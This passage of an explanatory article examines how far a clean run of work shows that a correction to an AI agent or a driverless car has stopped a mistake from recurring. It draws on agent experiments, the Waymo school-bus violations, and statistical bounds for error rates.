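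The definition of failure can also change the curve. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and count it as a success when an agent recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person for help. By that standard, a booking at the right hour is a failure if the agent guessed the offset. The failure rate could also fall just because the agent had begun to ask the manager about every call with Kathmandu. The office could draw a usable curve with this definition or with a simpler one based only on the calendar. But if it switches definitions at task 1,000, the curve may show growth or decline that the corrections didn't cause.

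## How often do corrected agents repeat their mistakes?

Experiments on agents give more direct evidence than the 70% planning average. In the second half of 2026, several groups corrected agents and then retested them in the situations where they had failed. Some corrections removed most of the errors, and others removed none.

### Lucky retries

Kansal and colleagues tested their Self-Direction method on an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The agent answered research questions, worked at a command line and handled office tasks such as email. When it failed a task, it reviewed its attempt and wrote up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. The system then used those examples to train one of its small add-ons to the model's weights, which took about a minute and a half.

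The researchers tested the agent in three further encounters with each of 185 tasks it had failed. They did the same with an agent that stored no lessons and just tried again. Both agents had up to two attempts per encounter, and an encounter counted as a success if either attempt succeeded.

| | With stored lessons | Retrying only |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 52 (28.1%) | 42 (22.7%) |
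| Solved at the first two | 40 (21.6%) | 22 (11.9%) |
| Solved at all three | 35 (18.9%) | 18 (9.7%) |

Of the 52 mistakes that the agent with lessons repaired once, 76.9% stayed repaired at the second encounter and 67.3% through the third. For the agent without lessons, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

The agent in the right-hand column solved 42 tasks it had failed before, although nobody had corrected it. Someone who had written a rule after each failure and tested it once would have credited the rules with all 42 successes, but 20 of those tasks would have failed at the next encounter. The agent with stored lessons solved 52 tasks at the first encounter, only ten more, so most of its repairs would probably have happened anyway. The lessons made a bigger difference to whether the agent succeeded again.

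Most of the recurrences came early. With lessons, 35 of the 40 repairs that held at the second encounter also held at the third (88%). Even without lessons, 18 of 22 did (82%). This is probably because lucky successes mostly drop out at the first retest, leaving the tasks that the agent can do reliably. The earlier formula for predicting clean runs, which assumes a uniform prior, gives a 67% chance of another success after the first and a 50% chance of two more. The agent did better than the formula predicts with lessons and worse without them.

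These figures overstate how often either agent would succeed with one attempt, because each encounter allowed two. The office's scheduling agent gets only one attempt at each booking. If the two attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 77% success rate per encounter would mean only 52% per attempt. The tasks were also hard. Even with a lesson, the agent failed 133 of the 185 at the first encounter, and in many of those cases it may have lacked an ability that no short lesson could teach.

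### Rules that name the missing step

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, tested corrections that are more like the office manager's rule. They looked for runs in which an agent had done the hard part of a task and then spoiled the result. In one run, the agent wrote a working server and checked that it answered, but the server shut down when the agent finished because the agent had started it inside its own session. They wrote rules that detect such a state and then insert a specific instruction, in this case to restart the server separately and test it again. A few rules block a harmful command instead.

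Three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family attempted each of 87 command-line tasks twice with rules and twice without. With the rules, the share of tasks solved in both attempts rose from 64.4% to 73.6% for Sol, the strongest model, from 55.2% to 60.9% for Terra and from 50.6% to 54.0% for Luna. Sol gained nine tasks that it solved both times and lost one. Luna gained nine and lost six, which could easily be chance. The runs with and without rules also took place on different dates, and Sol's rules were so broad that they intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the cost by 48%.

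A randomized experiment with Terra gives better evidence. On the 14 tasks that its rules covered, the agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the rules and 11 of 28 without them. In a third group, the system interrupted the agent at the same moments but gave only general advice to review its work, and the agent succeeded in 10 of 28. This suggests that the content of the rules, rather than the interruption, made the difference. But the estimate is imprecise. The 25-point gap between the rules and the general advice has a 95% interval of 7 to 46 points, and the main significance test gave a p-value of 0.06.

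Both authors co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies the rules, so they have a financial interest in the result. They also wrote the rules after studying failures on the same set of tasks. However, they finalized the rules and the schedule of the randomized experiment before it began, and they released the result of every attempt.

Agarwal and Jain also recorded whether the agent took the step that the rule called for. It did so in 11 of 24 attempts without rules and in 22 of 24 with them, so the share of attempts missing the step fell from 54% to 8%. But only 12 of those 22 attempts succeeded, because something else went wrong in the others. The rules therefore look far more effective if we count missing steps than if we count failed tasks. The office manager would likewise have to choose between counting bookings where the agent didn't look up the offset and counting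 bookings at the wrong hour.

### Remembering a failure without its cause

An agent's memory of its own failures can be much less useful. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a puzzle in which the player takes boards apart by moving their screws into free holes. If the free holes run out, the level is lost, but the game doesn't announce the loss. The researchers restarted the levels from six lost games and had Sol, Terra and Luna each retry them under three conditions, for 18 retries per condition.

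| What the agent kept from the lost game | Retries that ended in the same failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 18 |
| The full history | 16 of 18 |
| A summary of the failure that the agent wrote | 15 of 18 |

No retry solved the level. Memory clearly didn't help here, but these numbers don't show that it did harm. If memory made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 and 16 would arise by chance about 23% of the time. When the researchers repeated 15 of the retries, eight ended differently.

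The summaries suggest that memory didn't help because the agent misdiagnosed its failures. In a larger experiment with Sol alone, the agent wrote 24 summaries, and in every one it blamed the failure on problems such as a click that hadn't registered or a missing screenshot. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out, and in 15 summaries it said to continue with the failed plan on the next attempt.

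When the researchers correctly told Sol that the board was lost, it returned to a playable board in 23 of 24 runs, compared with 8 of 24 without the hint. But of the 45 runs that returned to a playable board after a hint of this kind, 34 ended in a new dead end within the five-minute limit.

Notes can prevent repeats when the mistake is simple. *AMBER* (2026) describes three web tasks in which two agents each tried a command called "clear", which the browser tool rejected. One agent kept a note of the error and never tried the command again. The other lost its note or never wrote one, and used the command eight times in one task and seven in another. These are selected examples from single tasks, so they don't show how often agents repeat mistakes. The agents could tell from the error message exactly what to avoid, whereas nothing on the puzzle's screen showed why the level was lost.

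An agent can also relearn a faulty rule that has been deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent may act on such a rule and later derive it again from the record of what it did.

### Why 81% is not a recurrence rate

*DeepEdu-F* reports the highest figure, with 81% of failures (115 of 142) resembling a later one. Its agent ran on a small model and worked through 500 questions about financial formulas. Of the 142 failures, 73 resembled at least five later ones, and 17 at least twenty.

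These counts depend on the 0.8 threshold for similarity in meaning. Every question was about financial formulas, so descriptions of two errors with different causes might still score above 0.8 because they share a subject and vocabulary.

Even with a perfect test of similarity, the percentage of mistakes that are repeated can be the same for agents with very different error rates. The scheduling agent made six time zone errors in its 120 baseline bookings, and five of the six (83%) were followed by another. If it had made six errors in 1,200 bookings, its error rate would have been ten times lower, but the percentage would still be 83%. To measure recurrence, we also have to count the times the agent could have repeated the mistake and didn't. We would also need a run without lessons to know whether the lessons had helped.

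*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that after an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 57% of later errors of all types. Such recovery is useful, but the 76% doesn't show that agents stop repeating mistakes, because an agent can only recover from an error it has made again. If the office's agent books the wrong hour and then corrects itself, attendees may already have received the wrong invitation.

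### Following corrections for longer

Most of these experiments return to a task only two or three times. This is enough to catch frequent mistakes but can miss rare ones. The scheduling agent, for example, would get three bookings in a row right 86% of the time without any correction. For a single mistake, three successes give an upper bound of 63% on the error rate.

Kansal and colleagues also ran their 89 command-line tasks eight times, and the number solved in all eight runs rose from 23 to 43. But the agent learned its lessons from scratch in each run, so the result doesn't show that any one lesson lasted. The agent also had up to three attempts per task, while the baseline counts only first attempts.

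In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) of Microsoft studied written rules over a longer period. They turned code review comments into rules for coding agents and tracked nine kinds of mistake for four weeks. After its rule was in place, each kind could have returned in six to ten working sessions. No kind returned in any of these 74 opportunities.

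This is the most encouraging record of the group, but it is still short. Treating all 74 sessions as one clean run gives an upper bound of 4% on the chance of a repeat per session. That calculation assumes that the nine mistakes are equally rare and independent, although they share the same 11 sessions. For a single mistake, the upper bound is 26% after ten clean sessions and 39% after six. There was also no comparison group. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code, and an agent investigating an outage may have no chance to make most of these mistakes.

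Meiklejohn's recurring bug shows that a quiet period can hide a failure. A background job in the app was supposed to check every minute whether a concert had started and mark it as live, but it misread dates and did nothing. Meiklejohn's coding agent repaired the job, but the next day it wrote a companion job with the same fault and undid the first repair. Another repair within minutes left the first job broken in a different way. Everything seemed fine until Meiklejohn noticed that no concert had gone live for two days.

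Meiklejohn says the bug happened five times, though the story includes only four. The story is an illustration, and we can't use it to estimate how often corrections fail, because people write about the bugs that keep coming back. Meiklejohn also says the agent's saved notes had never prevented a mistake, but when a note prevents a mistake, there is usually nothing to notice.

### What to expect before the quiet period

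We can put some of these results on a common scale by calculating the fix effectiveness of each correction.

| Correction | Errors without it | Errors with it | Fix effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own failure summary (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 | None |
| Stored lesson, first encounter (Kansal and colleagues) | 143 of 185 | 133 of 185 | 7% |
| Targeted rules, failed attempts (Agarwal and Jain) | 17 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 35% |
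| Targeted rules, missing steps (Agarwal and Jain) | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 85% |
| Server rule alone, Luna (Agarwal and Jain) | 10 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 80% |
| Server rule alone, Sol (Agarwal and Jain) | 14 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 86% |

The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the exact percentages matter less than their range. Corrections seem to work best when someone has identified the cause and the rule names a step the agent can take. The manager's time zone rule does this, which is a reason for optimism. But the agents tested were failing often before they were corrected, and nobody has shown that a rule would reduce a mistake by the same fraction if it occurred in only 5% of cases.

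Suppose the manager treats three outcomes as equally likely: the rule does nothing, removes 35% of the errors or removes 85%. The error rate would then be 5%, 3.25% or 0.75%, averaging 3.0%, and the chance of getting the first 60 bookings right would be 27%. After a clean month of 60 bookings, Bayes' theorem gives a 6% chance that the rule does nothing, a 17% chance that it removes 35% of the errors and a 78% chance that it removes 85%. The expected error rate falls to 1.4%, and the chance of another clean month is 52%.

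With the military figures, the same clean run lowered the expected error rate only from 1.5% to 1.3%, because that range left out rules that do little or nothing. The evidence from agents supports a more pessimistic starting estimate, so the manager learns more from a clean month.

A clean month doesn't show whether the agent meets the office's 1% standard, which requires a fix that removes at least 80% of the errors. The calculation gives a 78% chance that the agent meets it, but only because the manager assumed that a good rule removes 85% of the errors, leaving an error rate of 0.75%. If a good rule removes only 75%, the error rate is 1.25% and the agent misses the standard even with a good rule. The chance of a clean run of 60 is 64% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one, so a clean month is only weak evidence that the lower rate is correct.

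## Was the mistake absent, or did the situation that causes it not arise?

The office manager's month without a wrong booking counts as 60 exposures only because the office books two meetings a day across time zones. If it booked one a week, the same 30 days would contain about four bookings, and four correct bookings give an upper bound of 53% on the error rate. At that pace, it would need 14 months to reach 60 bookings.

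| Bookings across time zones | Exposures in 30 quiet days | Upper bound | Time to reach 60 | Time to reach 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 60 | 4.9% | 1 month | 5 months |
| One every two days | 15 | 18% | 4 months | 20 months |
| One a week | 4 | 53% | 14 months | nearly 6 years |
| One a month | 1 | 95% | 5 years | 25 years |

A mistake can make the situation that causes it rarer. After an agent's booking error makes someone miss a call with Singapore, colleagues may book such calls by hand for a few weeks, and the agent's record stays clean because it isn't handling the difficult bookings. A holiday month also reduces the number of these calls the agent has to book.

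### Counting the successes

Mistakes usually leave a trace, such as a complaint or a corrected invitation, but nobody records that a booking went well. A manager who has only a list of mistakes must therefore reconstruct the exposures from the calendar, which still has every meeting. A short script can pick out the meetings whose attendees were in places with different offsets on that date. The manager should try the script on the baseline period first. If it doesn't pick out all six known mistakes, its definition of an exposure is too narrow.

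Sometimes the log lacks the detail that matters. Suppose it lists 400 bookings of all kinds for the month but not where the attendees were. The manager can look up a random 100 of them by hand. If 15 cross time zones, the best estimate for the month is 60, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 94. A cautious manager would use 35, which raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 8.2%.

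### When nobody knows the trigger

Suppose the manager knows that some invitations go out with the wrong hour but not why. The manager can still count a broader class that is certain to include the trigger, such as all bookings. If the agent made 800 bookings in the baseline period and got six wrong, its error rate was 0.75% per booking. If nothing has changed, we would expect three errors in the 400 bookings since then, and the chance of seeing none is 4.9%. This is close to the earlier result, so counting all bookings works nearly as well, provided the trigger comes up as often as it used to.

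The situation that causes a mistake may not arise while the agent is being watched. American clocks go forward two or three weeks before European ones. Suppose all six of the agent's mistakes happened in those weeks of March, the manager adds the rule on 1 April, and the next 60 bookings are correct. None of those bookings exposed the agent to the situation that caused the mistakes, because by then the clocks had changed on both sides of the Atlantic. The agent could be just as likely to repeat the mistake in the last week of October, when European clocks go back a week before American ones.

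The old mistakes may point to the trigger. If all six involved New York, but only a third of bookings do, the chance of that happening by coincidence is (1/3)^6, or 0.14%. Checking 20 such features would raise the chance of finding a coincidence this strong to at most 3%, so New York would still be worth investigating. If a copy of the agent without the rule gets none of the quiet month's 60 requests wrong in several passes, the month probably didn't contain the trigger.

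### Mistakes that nobody noticed

The manager checked all 60 bookings. Many people rely on complaints instead, but not every wrong booking leads to one. An attendee may work out the right hour from context, or miss the call and blame themselves.

If someone notices a mistake with probability s, the chance that an exposure produces a noticed mistake is s × p. The clean-run formula then gives a bound on s × p, and dividing by s gives the bound on the error rate:

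p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

If people notice only half the mistakes, the upper bound for 60 exposures without a complaint doubles from 4.9% to about 9.7%. To meet its 1% standard, the office would need 598 exposures without a complaint rather than 299 checked bookings.

Finding s is the hard part. The manager's check of the 120 baseline bookings offers one way, because it found every mistake whether or not anyone had complained. If colleagues had complained about three of the six mistakes, the estimate for s would be 50%. But with only six mistakes, s could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, and at 12% the upper bound is 41%. Checking even a modest random sample of the bookings can therefore be more informative than waiting a long time for complaints.

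People may also become more or less likely to notice mistakes after the correction. They may watch closely for a week and then stop, or start complaining about things they used to ignore. If the manager checked every booking before adding the rule but relied on complaints afterward, the error rate would appear to fall even if the rule did nothing.

### Sixty bookings for one client

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each booking as an independent test. Sixty bookings with one client in Madrid are closer to one test repeated 60 times, since an agent that uses the right UTC offset for Madrid on Monday will probably use it on Tuesday. These bookings are weak evidence of how the agent would do with Kathmandu.

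Survey statisticians make a simple adjustment when results come in clusters like this. If each cluster has m members, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two members of the same cluster, the number of independent exposures that the record is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Every booking counts in full when ρ = 0, while each client counts only once when ρ = 1, however many bookings they make. (ρ = 1 was the extreme case for the 604 translations that four models made from 151 descriptions.) With ρ = 0.5, sixty bookings spread evenly over 12 clients count as 60/3 = 20 independent bookings.

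| How the 60 clean bookings are spread | Upper bound if ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clients, one each | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 12 clients, five each | 6.8% | 14% | 22% |
| 3 clients, 20 each | 13% | 41% | 63% |
| One client | 29% | 78% | 95% |

The adjustment is rough and, for clean runs, usually errs on the side of caution. The manager can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result in it is the same, but can get some idea of it from the baseline mistakes. Six mistakes with six different clients suggest a low ρ, and six with the same client suggest a high one. If the baseline doesn't help, the manager can assume the worst case and count clients instead of bookings.

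Both corrections can apply at once. If the 60 bookings are worth 20 and people notice half the mistakes, the upper bound is 28%.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in every state on an ordinary two-lane road. Waymo updated the software across its fleet to fix this, but the violations continued. In this case, an exposure is one encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped school bus.

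The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 22 September and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA had no other incidents on file, but it thought there had very likely been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

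After the Atlanta incident, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed the footage from its bus cameras. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had recorded many violations. Until then, Austin had seemed free of the mistake only because its recurrences had been missed.

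By then Waymo had found a cause, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the update that corrected this.

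In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours every morning and afternoon until it had a better fix, and Waymo refused. The five later violations don't show that the update failed, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 to between 19 August and 14 November, before Waymo had finished updating the fleet.

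The next violation is better evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Four days later Waymo announced a recall and said that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles and did not change how they drove, because all of them already had the update.

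That month Waymo also spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven buses lent by the district. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. One was on 19 December, when a Waymo moved through the opposite lane as a child was about to cross to the bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). There were others on 12 and 14 January. By early March the district had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid each on time (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

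On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the update was adequate and why the violations had continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed.

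### Why the counts differ

The published totals range from eight to 25 for Austin alone, mostly because they cover different periods and different kinds of event.

| Count | Where and when | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations (Waymo) | Any city, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Only those Waymo linked to the recalled fault |
| 19 violations (Austin ISD) | Austin, 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Any cause |
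| 23 (Blad) or 24 (School Transportation News) | Austin, August 2025 to January 2026 | Any cause |
| 25 tickets (The Texas Tribune) | Austin, August 2025 to early March 2026 | Any cause |
| 8 citations (Bot Mutiny) | Austin, period not given | Listed in NHTSA's query |
| 9 violations (Blad) | Atlanta, May 2025 to January 2026 | Any cause |

News reports of the 2026 query can be confusing on this point. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta alongside the statement that most incidents came after the update. But the 19 Austin violations come from the district's letter a year earlier, and all of them happened before the update was complete. The Atlanta figure is also lower than the nine its schools had already reported in January.

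Adding the 25 March violation to the 25 tickets gives about 26 for Austin, 19 before the update was complete and about seven after. About seven of 26 is not a majority, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents that are missing from Austin's list. They may have come from other cities or from Waymo's own monitoring. NHTSA keeps both the total and the number Waymo supplied confidential. Its eight Austin citations are close to the seven or so after the update, but this may be a coincidence.

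NHTSA also defines the mistake more broadly than Waymo does. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a bus that is about to load or unload, is doing so or is just finishing, and passing one at any time when its stop arm is out. Waymo's recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not linked to it. Some of those date from August, before the faulty release had reached most of the fleet.

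### The wrong answer from Michigan

The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened. Shortly before 8 a.m., a bus stopped on a wide street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars drove past the bus while the Waymo waited. The Waymo then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on.

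*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026) attributes the incident to human error in its headline. A person clearly gave the car the wrong answer, but the NTSB's report was preliminary and left the probable cause open. The investigators may also want to know why the car needed to ask, and why one wrong answer was enough to send it past a bus with its stop arms out.

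This was a recurrence if we define the mistake by the danger to a child crossing the street. But it isn't evidence that the November update failed to remove the fault it was written for, because the car's software didn't determine that the car was blocking the bus. The update could have removed that fault completely and still left violations with other causes. Similarly, an office could correct its agent's time zone lookup and still get the wrong time because a colleague typed in the wrong city.

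### Did the update help?

In Austin, the violation rate probably did fall, even allowing for school holidays. The district recorded 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks from 19 August to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. From 18 November to 25 March it recorded about seven in roughly 14 school weeks, or one every two weeks. If the rate per school week had stayed the same, the chance of 19 or more of the 26 violations falling in the earlier period would be less than 1%. The rate fell by about two thirds, which is a real improvement but far from a fix.

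There was much less public evidence when Waymo called its fixes sufficient on 5 December. If Austin's schools closed for the week of Thanksgiving, there had been nine school days since the rollout ended. At the old rate, Waymo's vehicles would have committed about three violations in that time, and they committed one. Even if the update had done nothing, there would have been a 24% chance of one violation or none. Waymo may have had better evidence from its own monitoring and simulations, since it reported validating the update before installing it.

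NHTSA's "majority" is compatible with an improvement too. The period after the update lasted almost a year, including about 35 school weeks, compared with 13 between the start of the Austin school year and 17 November. With an unchanged rate, 73% of the incidents would have come after the update. If the update had halved the rate, 57% would have. The majority therefore rules out a fall of more than about 63% per school week, but not a smaller one. (This assumes that NHTSA's incidents begin with that school year and that it looked equally hard for incidents in both periods. Its request for information went back three years, and older incidents would change the figures.)

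The fall in violations per encounter may have been larger, because Waymo was adding cars. NHTSA put the fleet at 2,000 in October 2025. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A later recall report from Waymo covers 3,791 up to April 2026, including a newer generation of its system. More cars meet more buses, so the same number of violations a week would mean a lower error rate. But none of these figures is for Austin alone.

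### No citations since March

Waymo said in response to the new query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. This is consistent with NHTSA's statement, because nearly all the incidents after the update could have happened in the first four months.

From the end of March to 9 November is 32 weeks, but hardly any school buses were running for much of that time. Texas schools usually close from late May until mid-August, and Austin's new school year had not yet started on 17 August, according to *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts for Austin* (Aldis, 2026). That leaves about 20 school weeks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 citations per school week in Austin, which is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025.

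At the winter rate of one citation every two weeks, Austin would have had about ten in that time. Solow's formula, which allows for the winter rate coming from only seven events, puts the chance of no citations at (14/34)^7, or 0.2%. If Waymo's statement is complete, either its cars improved again after March, they met fewer buses, or the district issued fewer tickets for the same behaviour.

Citations can miss violations. Waymo found the first event it links to the recalled fault, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it. Coverage in Austin is unusually good because all 519 of the district's buses have had cameras since 2024. When the cameras detect an apparent violation, they send footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If this process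 caught only half of the violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.3 per school week, still below the winter rate. In a city whose buses have no cameras, a year without citations might be very weak evidence that violations had stopped.

We can also try to estimate a violation rate per encounter. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 2,000 a week, 20 school weeks would contain 40,000 encounters, and no violations in 40,000 would give an upper bound on the rate of one in 13,000. If only a tenth of those encounters involved a bus whose camera could lead to a citation, the bound would be one in 1,300. If those 4,000 encounters took place at 100 bus stops, 40 at each, and encounters at the same stop had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only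 about 800 independent ones, and the bound would be one in 270. The last two steps use invented numbers and change the bound by a factor of almost 50.

In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymo had accepted the district's demand to keep its cars off the road during school hours, children would have been safer from them. But the cars would have met few buses, so a period without incidents would have given almost no evidence about the software.

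Peña also said that none of the Austin events had involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Waymo told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*) that, overall, its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. Those figures matter for deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all, but they can't show whether the update worked.

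Waymo's cars may well do better than the average driver around school buses. Drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. Waymo received 25 tickets between August and early March, roughly half a percent of the violations expected in that time. That is better than average only if its cars made up more than half a percent of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin.

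## What if the tasks or the model change after the run?

The scheduling agent's 60 clean bookings came from one month of one office's work. Its overall error rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of booking, weighted by how often each kind comes up. If the next month brings different cities or dates, the overall rate can change even if the agent stays the same.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the effect with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at three to four, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by reweighting the results to that ratio, because each had measured the accuracy for both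 animals. The office manager can't correct a clean run this way, because the observed error rate is zero for every kind of booking. Any weighted average is therefore also zero, and the kinds differ only in how much evidence the manager has about each.

### The least-tested kind sets the bound

A reactor's protection system must respond to many kinds of event, and nobody knows exactly how often each will occur. The usual calculation from a series of tests without failures assumes that the tests included these events in the same proportions as real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what engineers can claim when the proportions differ.

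Suppose exposures of kind i will make up a share s_i of future work, and the agent has handled n_i of them without a mistake. Its error rate on that kind, p_i, is unknown. The overall error rate in future will be the sum of s_i × p_i over all the kinds. The chance of the whole clean record is the product of (1 − p_i)^(n_i). As before, we rule out any set of error rates that would have produced this record less than 5% of the time. Because (1 − p)^n is never more than e^(−np), every set that survives must satisfy

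n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + … ≤ ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0

We can treat the 3.0 as a budget and look for the most harmful way to spend it. Raising the error rate on kind i uses up the budget in proportion to n_i and raises the overall error rate in proportion to s_i. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the kind with the largest ratio of future share to clean exposures:

upper bound = (largest s_i / n_i) × ln(1/0.05)

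If the task mix stays the same, s_i is n_i/n for every kind, so all the ratios equal 1/n and the formula reduces to the rule of three. The formula is always somewhat conservative, and very conservative when the worst kind has only a handful of exposures. When one kind i is much less tested than the rest, the exact bound is s_i × (1 − 0.05^(1/n_i)).

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests of five kinds. The commonest kind accounts for 1,500 of the tests and the rarest for six, or 0.2%. If real demands arrive in those proportions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the rarest kind turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, at the expense of the commonest. The bound rises about fortyfold, to 4%. Six clean tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% on that kind, which hardly mattered while the kind was rare. (The simple formula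 gives a 51-fold rise.)

Another 300 clean tests of the rarest kind would increase total testing by a tenth and bring the bound for the new mix back to about 1 in 1,000. The bound would then be most sensitive to growth in the next rarest kind, which has 234 tests. If that kind's share grew by ten percentage points instead, the bound would rise 2.3-fold. Adding 300 tests to each of the five kinds would protect the original bound against a ten-point rise in any of them, but would increase total testing by half.

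### Clock changes at the office

Suppose 3 of the scheduling agent's 60 clean bookings fell in a week when one attendee's clocks had changed and another's had not. In the weeks between the American and European clock changes, such bookings might make up half the total. Three clean bookings are consistent with an error rate of up to 63% on bookings of this kind, so the upper bound on the overall error rate rises from 4.9% with the old mix to half of 63%, or 32%, with the new one.

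To protect against one kind of task becoming more common after the run, Bishop and Povyakalo multiply the increase in its share of tasks by the length of the run, and add that many tasks of that kind. Here the share rises by 45 percentage points and the run is 60 bookings, so the manager needs 27 more clean bookings that involve a clock change.

| Future share of clock-change bookings | Upper bound from the 60 bookings | With 27 more clean clock-change bookings |
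|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in the run) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 13% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

The extra 27 bookings don't improve the bound if the mix stays the same, because ordinary bookings then limit it. They protect against a change in the mix, and rare kinds need few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system with 50 very rare kinds of demand. Five tests of each kind add at most 250 to the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. That is enough as long as none of the 50 kinds makes up more than about 0.1% of real demands.

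A kind of booking with no exposures is a bigger problem. If the run contained no calls with Kathmandu, the agent could get every one of them wrong. If such calls make up 2% of future bookings, the upper bound can't fall below 2%. No number of clean calls between London and Madrid would bring it down to the office's 1% standard.

All this requires someone to divide the bookings into kinds. Wiesbrock advises dividing them until the failure rate is probably the same for every case within a kind. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise gives each kind of situation its own failure probability. But finer divisions leave fewer exposures in each kind, so the bound gets worse. The manager might settle for four kinds: places whose offsets never change, clock changes, offsets that include part of an hour, and the date line.

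The future shares are also a guess, especially if agents face no fixed distribution of demands, as Rabanser and colleagues argue. If the manager knows only that no kind will exceed half the total, each kind needs

(0.5 / 0.01) × 3.0 = 150

clean exposures to meet the 1% standard. For four kinds that makes 600, twice what a fixed mix requires. Those 600 exposures would hold for any mix within the limit.

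### Replaying the trigger

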